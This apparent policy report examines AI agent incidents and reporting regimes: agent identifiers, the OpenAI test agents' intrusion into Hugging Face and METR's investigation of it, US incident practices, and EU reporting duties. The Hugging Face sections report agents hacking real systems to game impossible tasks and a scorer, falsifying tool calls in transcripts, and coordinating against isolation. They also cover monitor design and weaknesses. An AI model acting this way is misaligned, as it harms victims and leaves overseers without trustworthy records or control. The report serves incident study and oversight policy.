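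Evasion is a harder problem. A criminal will leave the identifier off, and the agent will look like any other anonymous visitor to the site. Identifiers would mainly help trace agents whose operators are willing to be found, which is still useful when a well-known company's agent does something the company never intended. An agent might also remove its identifier if that helped it finish a task. To prevent this, the developer should attach the identifier at a network gateway that the agent can't change.

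Open-source agents may have no company that can add an identifier to their traffic. A user who runs OpenClaw with a downloaded model on a home computer can delete any code that adds one. Cloud hosts and companies that sell access to models could label the agents that depend on them, but agents run entirely at home would not be covered. Sites could refuse all unlabelled automated traffic, but this would also shut out legitimate archives, researchers and small developers. Identifiers can't reasonably be expected to cover every agent, so a government would be making a serious mistake if it treated unlabelled traffic as human.

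### Canada's consultation

Canada's public consultation on AI transparency, which covered some of these questions, ran from 23 July to 23 September, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Have your say on advancing AI transparency in Canada* (2026). It closed five days before Transluce told the government about the archive, so respondents could not draw on the case.

*Enhancing trust in artificial intelligence through increased transparency*, a discussion paper from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, asks who should disclose the use of agents, what they should record about agents' activities, and to whom they should disclose it. It also asks whether existing tools, market practices and laws are enough. Possible measures include disclosing what an agent has the power to do, how people oversee it, and the chain of custody when agents deal with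 one another. The department notes that industry is working on detailed activity logs and verifiable identity credentials but that this work is "not yet mature", and it leaves open whether government action would add anything.

The chapter on agents is mostly about the people and businesses that use them. Its main example is a shopping agent that orders twelve packages instead of one package of twelve. Owners of websites that agents visit uninvited get much less attention, although they would benefit most from credentials they could check.

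A separate chapter covers how to define a serious AI incident and how to encourage companies to report one despite the risk of liability. It mentions aviation, where confidential reporting shields participants from most liability. Thirteen failed requests to an archive would probably fall below any threshold for a serious incident, so Canada would need a separate way to report near-misses. It would also need to apply any record-keeping duty to developers' internal tests, because the possible measures refer to "deployed" systems, which would leave out test agents like the one in the Medicare case.

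## The Hugging Face intrusion and independent investigation

Transluce had to work from public records. Investigators can see much more when a developer gives them access, but the developer sets the terms. The best-documented example involves Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets.

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face's production systems. They ran commands on its servers, collected credentials and copied some private data and code. These test agents had reduced safeguards, although one of the two models behind them, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also publicly available.

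### METR's terms and access

OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to examine how the agents had behaved. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI between 29 July and 16 August. They describe the terms of the investigation in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI chose the period to be covered, 26 June to 13 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions about the models, their instructions, their actions and reasoning, any concealment or cooperation, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test itself had contributed.

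The agreement left out how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security compromise went, whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, and whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs were adequate. A regulator would probably have started with these questions.

METR received transcripts that included the agents' raw chains of thought, the text a model generates as it works through a task. It also received the contents of an improvised message board the agents had used, and it spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. It could not search OpenAI's systems itself or run the main model, which OpenAI had restricted access to after the incident. The original plan was a single two-day visit.

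| Visit, 2026 | Records available | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 transcripts, then 200 more; the full message board arrived late on the last day | Too little time and data for confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | About 285 transcripts and the full message board | A better picture, but most of the relevant activity was missing from the transcripts |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 transcripts in total | A nearly complete record, and the discovery that agents had falsified parts of it |

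The extra visits let METR trace far more of the messages to the agents that wrote them. After the second one, METR could match only three of 15 messages about the attack to an agent in its transcripts. A larger check by OpenAI found that roughly 30% could be matched. With the final set of transcripts, METR traced 99 of 100 sampled messages to an agent.

### What METR found

About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as set and were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. In their recorded reasoning, the agents assumed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had obtained the answer, though OpenAI's version of the test did not include this check. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues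 about this scorer.

At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained falsified tool calls, in which the recorded command differed from the one that ran. All the examples METR found were small experiments. Agents often noted that the attack was outside their task. A search found three to six agents that considered alerting a person, but none did.

METR could not read all of this itself, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. It relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to search and summarise them, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis and a number of errors. Rieger (2026) blamed this partly on OpenAI, which gave METR only two days with the full dataset. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models under investigation, an obvious conflict of interest. METR noticed no lies in the analysis but could not rule them out. Hugging Face had avoided this problem by running its own analysis on GLM-5.2,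 a model that anyone can download. OpenAI could have let METR run a similar model on OpenAI's premises as a check.

### Three accounts of the same event

Hugging Face published the first account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), on 16 July, before it knew whose model had attacked it. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's later timeline, which reconstructs about 17,600 of the agents' actions. The company recovered these from the agents' logs on an outside server and matched them with its own logs. The logs are good evidence of what the agents did, but the agents' reasoning was in OpenAI's transcripts.

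When OpenAI (2026) accepted responsibility on 21 July, it wrote that its models had broken in to obtain test solutions. METR thought the agents were motivated more by getting information about the scorer, since many were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution. The two motives overlapped. METR's analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour linked 97 to an interest in the scorer and 89 to an interest in solutions or records of earlier attempts. By August, OpenAI had moved closer to METR's view. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) acknowledges that many agents kept attacking days after they had found the correct answer. The difference matters for prevention because hiding the answers would not have stopped an agent that was looking for the scorer's code.

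The accounts also conflict on tampering. In its technical report, OpenAI wrote that none of the tampering it observed had affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. METR found falsified entries in the transcripts OpenAI gave it, and guessed that a scoring model would have read the same kind of transcript. Both statements could be true if OpenAI's monitors use a different record, but neither organisation explains the discrepancy. Both published on 26 August, and METR had not seen OpenAI's report beforehand.

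Independent work helped settle a smaller point, the number of models involved. Someone familiar with the matter said there were three, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks*. OpenAI counted two, and METR's evidence supported that, with about 95% of the agents running on the internal research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. Another model took part in later activity inside OpenAI's network, which may explain the higher count.

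OpenAI's account is the most useful source on the slow response, which METR had agreed not to examine. An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board in late May. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to a test of the same kind, and the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop it. On 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced the break-in, OpenAI connected it to its own agents. These admissions are credible because they are embarrassing to OpenAI, but METR did not check them.

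### Describing software in human terms

Rieger complained that even METR's researchers describe agents as "misleading" or "colluding", and pointed readers to a discussion of human responsibility between the AI critic Ed Zitron and the computer scientist Cal Newport. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, had made a similar criticism in July, before METR reported. According to The Korea Times' *What to know about AI hacking blamed on rogue OpenAI models* (2026), he argued that people had decided to switch off the safeguards, that the system had followed its prompt, and that talk of an AI acting on its own shifts some criticism away from the company.

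Cools is right about the safeguards but less convincing about the prompt. METR found that the instructions told each agent to use one specified vulnerability and warned that any other method would fail. No person told the agents to attack Hugging Face. In the same article, Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University said the attack showed the highest level of autonomy yet seen in a cyber operation using a language model. Some agents declined to join, and OpenAI quotes reasoning in which they called the attack unethical. An account limited to staff decisions would miss this variation among agents, which investigators need to understand to predict what other agents will do.

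However, the criticism exposes a weakness in METR's evidence about motives. The counts of 97 and 89 came from an AI classification that METR had no time to inspect carefully, and METR warns that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious code change with a harmless description, and GPT-5.6 Sol's write-up did not make clear that this was deceptive. Investigators can reduce the problem by reporting the action and the recorded text first, and presenting any motive as an inference. Anyone with the records can check that the description was false, whether or not they think software can intend to deceive.

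### Investigations, audits and tests before release

METR investigated after an event. Outsiders can also audit a company periodically against a standard or test a model before its release. Each method is suited to different weaknesses.

| | Agent vulnerabilities it can find | Vulnerabilities it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation after an event | The actual sequence of actions, including cooperation between agents and combinations of small flaws | Weaknesses that have not yet caused a noticed event |
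| Periodic audit | Excessive permissions, gaps in monitoring, unclear authority to stop an agent | Unknown software flaws, behaviour that no criterion covers, changes since the last visit |
| Testing before release | Dangerous abilities, known attacks such as prompt injection, behaviour in the set-ups testers choose | Customers' settings, third-party plug-ins, memory that builds up over weeks |

Only testing before release can keep a dangerous product from reaching customers. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, has measured how well models such as GPT-5.6 Sol can carry out long cyber operations, and OpenAI concluded from the intrusion that this ability carries over to real systems. A model's tendency to misuse the ability is harder to measure. OpenAI found that the tendency to compromise infrastructure during the test can fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model runs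 with ChatGPT's usual prompt and software. This is reassuring about ChatGPT, but many customers build agents with their own prompts and software, so testers would need to try several set-ups and state which ones they used.

They would also need to run many agents together. The message board grew out of experiments in which OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in parallel, so testing one agent at a time would not have revealed it. Such tests are themselves risky, as this one showed.

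An audit would probably have had the best chance of preventing the intrusion. OpenAI already ran automated monitors on the chains of thought in many training runs and most internal coding work, but not in these tests. If a standard had required monitoring of internal tests, an auditor could have found the gap in June by comparing a list of active tests with a list of monitored ones. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The estimate may be optimistic because OpenAI made it after studying the incident.

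Some weaknesses appear only once an agent is in use, such as OpenClaw's exposed control panels and malicious plug-ins, which a test of the underlying model would not have revealed. Deployed agents are also harder to investigate afterwards. METR had no separate operator to ask for records, because OpenAI had both developed and operated the agents.

An investigation can also lead to new entries in the public vulnerability catalogues. OpenAI told the vendor of a third-party program about flaws its agents had found in it, and one is now listed as CVE-2026-66384. Other users of the program can act on that record, but the record doesn't cover agents' tendency to cheat on impossible tasks.

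### Access, money, standards and secrecy

METR's access depended on OpenAI's goodwill, and a less cooperative company could have provided less. On 3 August, METR proposed a broader set of records that would have shown whether anything was missing, but offered to go ahead without them if its report could describe the gap. OpenAI chose this option because it was faster. It supplied most of what METR wanted only after the second draft of the report showed how incomplete the transcripts were.

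METR had already proposed in July that AI companies log such incidents systematically and open the most serious ones to deeper investigation, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Better logs would have saved time here, because the transcripts did not show when each action took place and METR had to reconstruct the times. Companies and investigators could also agree on a minimum set of records before an incident occurs.

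The evidence may be worse in future investigations. METR could describe much of the agents' reasoning only because the transcripts contained it in a mostly readable form. In a letter to OpenAI, Senator Blumenthal (2026) cited reports that changes to the company's newer model, GPT-6 Astra, had made it even less auditable.

METR took no fee, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000. Its work also depends on good relations with AI companies, and it admits it worried that its report might discourage them from inviting investigators in future. This worry affected its judgement calls during drafting and editing, although METR stands by its conclusions. A paid auditor would face the same pressure and could also lose income. Refusing fees helps, but it limits how many cases a nonprofit can take on. It would be better for developers to pay into a common fund and for someone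 else to choose the investigator.

The lack of standards is a separate problem. METR had questions to answer but no criteria for deciding whether OpenAI had been careful enough. OpenAI planned to review the incident with its own safety committees under its own framework. It told reporters that one of these committees was overseeing the review, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). A federal recommendation to use external auditors will achieve little unless the auditors have criteria to apply.

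An auditor could reasonably start with OpenAI's new internal rules. The company now requires chain-of-thought monitoring in all reinforcement learning and all evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The auditor could check both rules by sampling runs and comparing the times of alerts and pauses.

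Confidentiality limited what the public could learn. OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in METR's private version. It also withheld some information about how the main model was trained and used, which could help outsiders judge whether other models are likely to behave the same way. METR changed some of the report's emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments on the drafts.

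METR's solution was to state at the front of the report that, except where the text notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. Other investigators should copy this safeguard, which takes little effort, though readers still have to trust METR's judgement of what was important. A public body with an unredacted copy could check that judgement without exposing trade secrets. OpenAI also had the security company CrowdStrike validate its findings, but it retained CrowdStrike to assist its lawyers, and such work can be legally privileged.

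Blumenthal also cited reports that OpenAI had restricted independent auditing of the incident. The limits on METR's scope and on what it could quote partly support these reports. But OpenAI invited METR back twice, and METR described OpenAI's staff as very forthcoming.

### The role of governments

METR's team included no government officials, and the questions were between METR and OpenAI. But Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement, and OpenAI told Business Standard that it had shared its findings with law enforcement and other government bodies. Combs (2026) reported in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* that the FBI declined to comment, so it is unclear whether a criminal investigation followed.

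Members of Congress responded mostly with letters. On 10 August, Representative Greg Casar led dozens of members in asking OpenAI for information, including its logs. According to Casar's reply, OpenAI answered by pointing to a conference talk, its own publications and METR's report. The Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026) called this insufficient because OpenAI had not released the logs, and criticised the investigation's "limited scope". Two members of the House Homeland Security Committee asked OpenAI for a briefing (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, *Ogles and Ramirez request briefing from OpenAI following serious AI security incident*). MeriTalk reported that nineteen House members also urged the Speaker to schedule hearings with the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic.

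Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation as chair of a Senate subcommittee. He accused OpenAI of leaving important details out of its technical report, according to CyberScoop.

US authorities could have compelled disclosure of some of the evidence, since congressional committees can issue subpoenas and criminal investigators can seek warrants. A letter from individual members of Congress cannot compel disclosure. But no federal law appears to have required OpenAI to admit independent technical investigators. In Public Citizen's *Congress Must Investigate the OpenAI–Hugging Face Security Incident*, advocacy groups complained that AI companies face no legally binding standards for safety, security or transparency.

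If Congress had subpoenaed the logs, its staff would also have needed specialists and a lot of computing power to make sense of the same enormous transcripts that METR struggled with. A public investigation board could keep specialists and computing power available between incidents.

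## US federal practices for reporting agent incidents

The US agencies NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* on 16 October 2026, three months after Hugging Face disclosed its break-in. It advises developers on what to do when an agent exceeds its task. Its ten voluntary practices are mainly for organisations that train or test agents, and the last three cover whom to tell about an incident.

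ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that the agencies write "super intelligence", or SI, because a recent executive order requires them to use that term for AI in official documents. They define an "SI agent" much as NIST already defined an AI agent, so the practices aren't limited to a new kind of machine.

### From the AI Action Plan to the October practices

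In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House recommended that NIST include AI incidents in existing federal doctrine and best practice for incident response. In January 2026, NIST requested information on the related problem of securing agents, though some respondents also wanted the government to help with information-sharing.

NIST held a workshop on AI incidents on 14 May that drew more than 400 participants, according to its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). NIST's slides from the workshop, *AI Incident Management*, describe two strands of work. One would update cybersecurity practice to deal with attacks on AI systems. The other would deal with misuse and malfunction, particularly where they harm national security or public safety. An agent that breaks into another company's server doesn't clearly belong to either strand, because the developer would see the incident as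 a malfunction and the victim would see it as a cyberattack.

Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies said over the summer that their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations. Many of the companies' researchers thought there could have been hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes. This probably explains why the October practices concentrate on training and testing.

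NIST plans to revise SP 800-61, its main guide to incident response, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Part A would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI, and a possible Part B would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. NIST has set no deadlines for either part.

### What counts as an incident

The agencies define an "SI control incident" as an occurrence in which agents take "significant uninstructed actions that compromise explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures". The operator must have imposed those limits to define the task or to keep people in charge of it. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. An incident can qualify without harming anyone outside the company, and because the limits can be implicit, the operator need not have written a rule against what the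 agent did.

A "near-miss" is an occurrence that did not become a control incident but "presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so".

The existing federal definition of a cybersecurity incident covers unlawful threats to information and systems, and actual or threatened violations of the law, security policies or acceptable use policies. The agencies explain that a system or its information is the target of a cybersecurity incident, while an AI system is the source of a control incident, and one event can be both.

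| Event | Cybersecurity incident? | SI control incident? |
|---|---|---|
| A test agent looking for statistics breaks into a government server without instructions to do so | Yes, for the server's owner | Yes |
| Hidden text in an email makes an assistant send private files to an attacker | Yes | No, because an attacker gave the instruction |
| A purchasing agent with valid access pays a supplier without the required approval | Only if the payment broke a law or a relevant policy | Yes, if the payment is significant |
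| A tool for building agents has an unpatched flaw that nobody has used | Usually not | No, and normally not a near-miss either |

The intrusion, which closely resembles the Medicare breach, is the easiest to classify because nobody told the agent to break in.

In a footnote, the agencies say they consider actions that result from a prompt injection to be instructed, and so do not treat them as the primary cause of a control incident. A sensible reason for this is that a hijacked agent has a human attacker behind it, and cybersecurity staff already have procedures for attackers. But it leaves the best-known weakness of deployed agents largely outside the new category. If an agent went further than the attacker asked, for example by deleting logs to finish the job, that might still count.

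The payment's category depends on its cause. The agencies list unauthorised financial transactions among their examples of control incidents outside the cyber domain. But the same transfer would be a prompt injection if the supplier's invoice contained hidden instructions, or ordinary fraud if a dishonest employee had told the agent to pay. The company may need days to work out the cause from its logs, so it would do better to report early with the cause marked as unknown than to wait until it can choose the right category.

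The unused flaw meets neither of the new definitions, because both require an occurrence and the flaw is a condition. It belongs in the CVE system, and CISA would add it to its list of exploited vulnerabilities only after an attack. The flaw could still lead to a near-miss. For example, a test agent might discover that the flaw gives it a way onto the open internet, but the test ends before the agent goes any further. That would be worth reporting even though the agent did no damage.

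The new definition helps with a problem that Anthropic had raised with NIST, in which an agent pieces together salaries it was barred from looking up. This could now count as a control incident because the agent defeated the purpose of the ban, but it would not if a user had asked for the salaries.

Reports of "significant" incidents will be hard to compare, because the agencies ask each organisation to set its own criteria and severity scores and leave a common scoring method to future work. Until there is one, a developer that reports ten incidents may simply have a lower threshold than a developer that reports two.

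### Monitoring and evidence

Many of the practices concern containment, such as limiting what agents can reach, shutting them down and checking the controls before a restart. The monitoring practices matter more for reporting, because a developer can't report an incident it never noticed.

The lawyer Frances Green describes the federal practices in the National Law Review. Developers should define what each agent may do, then monitor the model, the harness, the host machine, the network and the agent's recorded reasoning. They should also set up "canaries", decoys that reveal when an agent has gone outside its limits. Agents should have no access to the monitoring software or its logs. If the monitor is itself a language model, developers should assume that the text it reads may contain an attack on it.

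This last warning applies to most of the industry. According to Johnson, METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that the amount of data involved had led frontier companies to rely almost entirely on AI systems to monitor their models during tests. The agencies want people to help test those monitors.

Several of the practices on evidence would have made METR's work on the Hugging Face attack easier. The agencies recommend tamper-resistant logs with timestamps, which METR did not have. They also recommend that people verify the key facts and that models from a different family cross-check them, but METR had to rely on one of the models behind the attack.

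Companies should also give outsiders a way to report an agent's behaviour to them, so that a group like Transluce or the owner of an affected website knows whom to contact.

### Who receives the information

The reporting practices separate the people who need to repair something from the agencies that study why it happened.

| Recipient | What the developer shares | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Owners of compromised or exploited systems | A notice, then timelines and transcripts for their response teams | Voluntary under the practices |
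| Evaluators, infrastructure providers and other developers | Lessons learned | Voluntary |
| CISA and law enforcement | Cyber incident reports | Compulsory where a law applies |
| CAISSI (NIST's AI centre) and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center | Control incidents and near-misses, especially what the agent did without permission and why | Voluntary, after any compulsory report |
| The public | Details, where appropriate, as early as feasible | Voluntary unless a law applies |

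The first row includes third parties that were not the agent's final target. On a reasonable reading, that would cover a service like Arquivo.pt if an agent exploited it to attack another site. This is valuable because an intermediary may hold the only record of where the requests came from, and may delete that record if nobody tells it about the problem.

When an agent breaks into another organization's systems, the victim's report to CISA would describe which systems it entered and what it took, while the developer's report to CAISSI would describe what the agent was supposed to be doing and how it came to do something else. CAISSI, which also tests agents, could check whether other models behave the same way. But someone would have to notice that the two reports concern the same incident, and the victim may not know at first whose agent attacked it. Hugging Face, for example, did not.

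CISA already gives each report an incident ID, which reporters use to attach samples of malicious code. If developers included that ID in their reports to CAISI, matching the reports would be easy. This would work only once the developer and the victim were in contact, which is another reason to notify victims early.

On 9 November, CISA released a new version of its online form for voluntary incident reports. The agency estimates that an organisation needs 30 minutes to gather the information and fill in the form, which doesn't require signing in. According to Help Net Security's *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked* (2026), organisations state on the form whether the incident involved malware, hacking techniques, attempts to trick people or an insider threat, and the form uses terms from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods. Consistent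 terms help analysts connect attacks on different organisations. A hijacked AI agent could plausibly be reported under hacking or trickery, so the report should state that an AI agent was involved.

### What the law already requires

Federal civilian agencies must report cyber incidents to CISA, and defence contractors must report them to the Department of War within 72 hours of discovery. Listed companies must disclose an incident to the Securities and Exchange Commission within four business days of determining that it is material (Mondaq, *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates*). California and New York have their own reporting laws for AI developers.

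Federal contractors outside defence may soon have a similar duty. Mondaq's *Proposed Rule On CUI And CUI Incident Reporting Would Create New Requirements* (2026) describes a June proposal that would give them 72 hours to report incidents affecting controlled unclassified information, meaning government information that is sensitive but not secret. A Senate bill would also require big AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

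The broadest federal duty to report cyber incidents is not yet in force. Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in March 2022, but the duty begins only when CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA published a draft rule in April 2024, then missed the legal deadline of October 2025 and later targets of May and September 2026. It sent the final version to the White House for review on 1 October, and the review was still going on as of 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). CISA has also updated its incident reporting form, but the new form does not change anyone's legal duties.

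The CIRCIA final rule is expected to take effect in early 2027, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026). Companies in 16 sectors, including information technology, would have to report a substantial incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it had happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours. Most small businesses would be exempt, but the rule would still cover about 316,000 organisations, according to an estimate in Infosecurity Magazine's *US* (2026). CISA would be able to issue subpoenas, and under the draft, organisations would have to keep records of a reported incident for two years. Any of these details could change in the final text.

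The rule would require fewer reports of agent incidents than its size suggests. It applies when a covered company experiences an incident that jeopardises information or an information system. If the rule had been in force when Hugging Face's systems were attacked, and Hugging Face had been large enough to be covered, the company would have had to report the attack within 72 hours. OpenAI is also in a covered sector, but the rule does not seem to require a company to report that its agent broke into someone else's servers.

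A victim also can't report an incident it hasn't detected. The 72 hours start when the company reasonably believes an incident has happened, so a rule like this would not have shortened the month in which OpenAI knew of the Medicare breach but Services Australia did not.

### Victims, deployed agents and identity records

In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article published in TechRadar on 3 December, Parnes (2026) argues that the October practices do little for victims or for the operators of deployed agents, and that records of identity are missing. Ariel Parnes works for Mitiga, a security vendor that could benefit if more organisations decided they needed help with such incidents.

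Some of this criticism faults the document for omitting material outside its intended scope. The agencies put "Training and Evaluation" in the title and name organisations that train or test highly capable agents as the primary audience. CISA described the intended subjects as "particularly pre-deployment, cutting edge SI agents with reduced safeguards". Operators of deployed agents can also use the five countries' joint guidance from May.

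However, the agencies say that the practices may also apply to deployers, and their definition of a control incident includes actions during an agent's use. Under that definition, a company whose purchasing agent makes an unauthorised payment has had a control incident, but much of the advice that follows would be useless to it. A developer can preserve model weights and pause similar agents, but a customer that rents a model has no weights and cannot see what the vendor's other customers are doing. Such a customer needs a list of the records to request from the vendor.

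Parnes makes a stronger case about victims. The practices call for developers to notify victims and share transcripts with them, which would have greatly helped Services Australia. But they include no guidance for victims on what to do next, which might have shortened the nine days that OpenAI's news stayed inside the Australian government. A one-page checklist for recipients of a developer's notice would take little effort to write and could cover which logs to save, which questions to ask the developer and which national body to call.

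Identity records show which account or key an agent used, who issued it and what it gave access to. They matter because an agent using a stolen password looks like the password's owner. The developer's transcript may show that the agent took a credential, but usually only the system's owner can say what else that credential unlocked. The agencies recommend revoking any credentials an agent has accessed, and cite federal guidance on protecting identity tokens. But Green's list of the evidence developers should preserve mostly covers the model and its environment, and has no separate item for identity records.

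People without a commercial interest have probably made the same point. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants in the May workshop, who came from government, universities and industry, wanted better control of the accounts, credentials and permissions that agents use. They also asked for common reporting formats. NIST could combine the two requests by including a field in the report form for every account and key the agent used.

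### Voluntary or compulsory reporting

Speed is one good reason to keep reporting voluntary. The agencies produced their practices within about three months of the Hugging Face attack, while the critical infrastructure rule is still unfinished more than four years after Congress ordered it. Voluntary practices are also easier to correct. There is no agreement yet on how serious a control incident must be to be worth reporting, so a legal definition written this year could easily be wrong.

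A badly drafted reporting requirement could also produce more reports than the government can handle. Companies objected that CISA's 2024 draft rule would overwhelm the agency with reports of minor incidents and collect sensitive information from victims, according to Mondaq's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity On Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026). These companies have an interest in reporting less, but their concern about volume is reasonable. Agents that constantly run into access controls could generate far more near-misses than any team of analysts could read.

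Voluntary practices may acquire some legal force. Green expects them to become a benchmark for judging whether a company designed and deployed its AI reasonably, and she thinks contracts and insurance questionnaires will adopt the definitions. But her article also advises companies to have lawyers direct their investigations where appropriate, so that the results can stay confidential. A company that follows this advice may investigate an incident thoroughly without sharing its report with CAISSI.

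The main argument for compulsory reporting is that the US government has already tried voluntary reporting for ordinary cyberattacks. Congress moved to compulsory reporting after major attacks such as SolarWinds and Colonial Pipeline, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). The government wanted to understand the threats to US networks better. Missing reports are a serious handicap because an attack on many organisations often becomes visible only when someone combines their reports, as SC Media's *One report, many missions* argues. Underreporting could be worse for agent incidents, since the most careless developers have the most to lose by reporting them.

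*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes a much stricter scheme. Before releasing a frontier system, developers would write a "national security case" explaining why it is safe enough. Any event that weakens a claim in that case would be an incident. The developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it, and the agency could demand the information it needed to find the cause. This avoids arguments about the word "significant", because each developer's own claims set the threshold, but it would also give developers a reason to claim as little as possible. The scheme could also miss events like the Medicare breach, because the case is due before public release and a model still in internal testing might not have one.

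A narrow duty would avoid most of the objections. Congress could require a developer or operator to notify the victim and CISA within 72 hours of discovering that its agent had entered someone else's system without permission. Such events are serious and fairly easy to recognise, and the critical infrastructure rule seems to leave reporting them to the victim. Reporting near-misses and incidents inside a company could stay voluntary for now. The developer should not have to establish the cause before sending the first notice, since the system's owner can start fixing the vulnerability without knowing why the agent exploited it.

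## The European Union's reporting duties for AI and software flaws

The October practices leave most American reporting about agents up to developers, but EU law requires some of it. In July 2025, the EU and China were the only jurisdictions that required incident reports for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). Since September 2026, software makers in the EU have also had to report flaws that attackers are using. Three separate reporting duties can apply to one agent, and they may fall on different companies.

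### Who has to report what

Two of the duties are in the AI Act, the EU's 2024 general law on AI. In the Act, a "provider" is the company that develops a system or model and puts it on the market, and a "deployer" is roughly what this report calls the operator. Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk systems, which include AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices, and AI intended for certain sensitive uses, such as judging whether someone can repay a loan. Article 55 applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", in practice the most capable ones.

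The third duty is in Article 14 of the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for "products with digital elements", meaning most hardware and software sold in the EU. The duty applies to manufacturers whether or not their products contain AI.

| | AI Act, Article 73 | AI Act, Article 55 | Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Provider of a high-risk system | Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Manufacturer |
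| To whom | The market surveillance authority where the incident occurred, or in some cases the EU's AI Office | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency, through one platform |
| Trigger | A serious incident | A serious incident | A flaw that attackers are exploiting, or a severe incident affecting the product's security |
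| Deadline | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | "Without undue delay" | First warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 hours, final report later |
| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | €15 million or 3% | €15 million or 2.5% |
| Position in December 2026 | No practical effect until December 2027 | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 | In force since 11 September 2026 |

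Both AI Act duties depend on the term "serious incident". DLA Piper (2025) defines this as a failure of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The law firm adds that many of these terms are vague or undefined in the Act. But the harm must have happened, so near-misses don't count.

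The European Commission's *Article 73* requires a provider to report as soon as it establishes that its system probably caused the incident, with 15 days as the outer limit. The provider can send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, but it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later analysis. That rule would be useful for agents, because a developer that rewrites an agent's instructions on the first day may destroy the best evidence of what went wrong. It also gives the developer a good reason to report early. Once notified, the authority has seven days to take appropriate measures.

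Article 55 requires providers to "keep track of, document and report" serious incidents and possible remedies, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, but it does not set a number of days. The Code of Practice, which model providers can voluntarily follow to show that they comply, gives signatories two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. On 4 November 2025, the Commission published a reporting form that follows the Code, according to Digital Policy Alert. Filing the form does not count as an admission of wrongdoing.

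### What the 2026 amendments postponed

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) took effect six days earlier and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as lending, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Lawmakers blamed late technical standards and the slow appointment of national authorities.

The amendments postponed Article 6, which sets out which systems are high-risk. They did not postpone Article 73, which is in a different chapter, but providers have in effect nothing to report under it until Article 6 applies. Companies also have little official guidance on applying Article 73. The Act required the Commission to issue guidance by 2 August 2025, and the Commission published a draft, *AI Act* (2025), on 26 September of that year. Latham & Watkins expected the final version to apply from August 2026.

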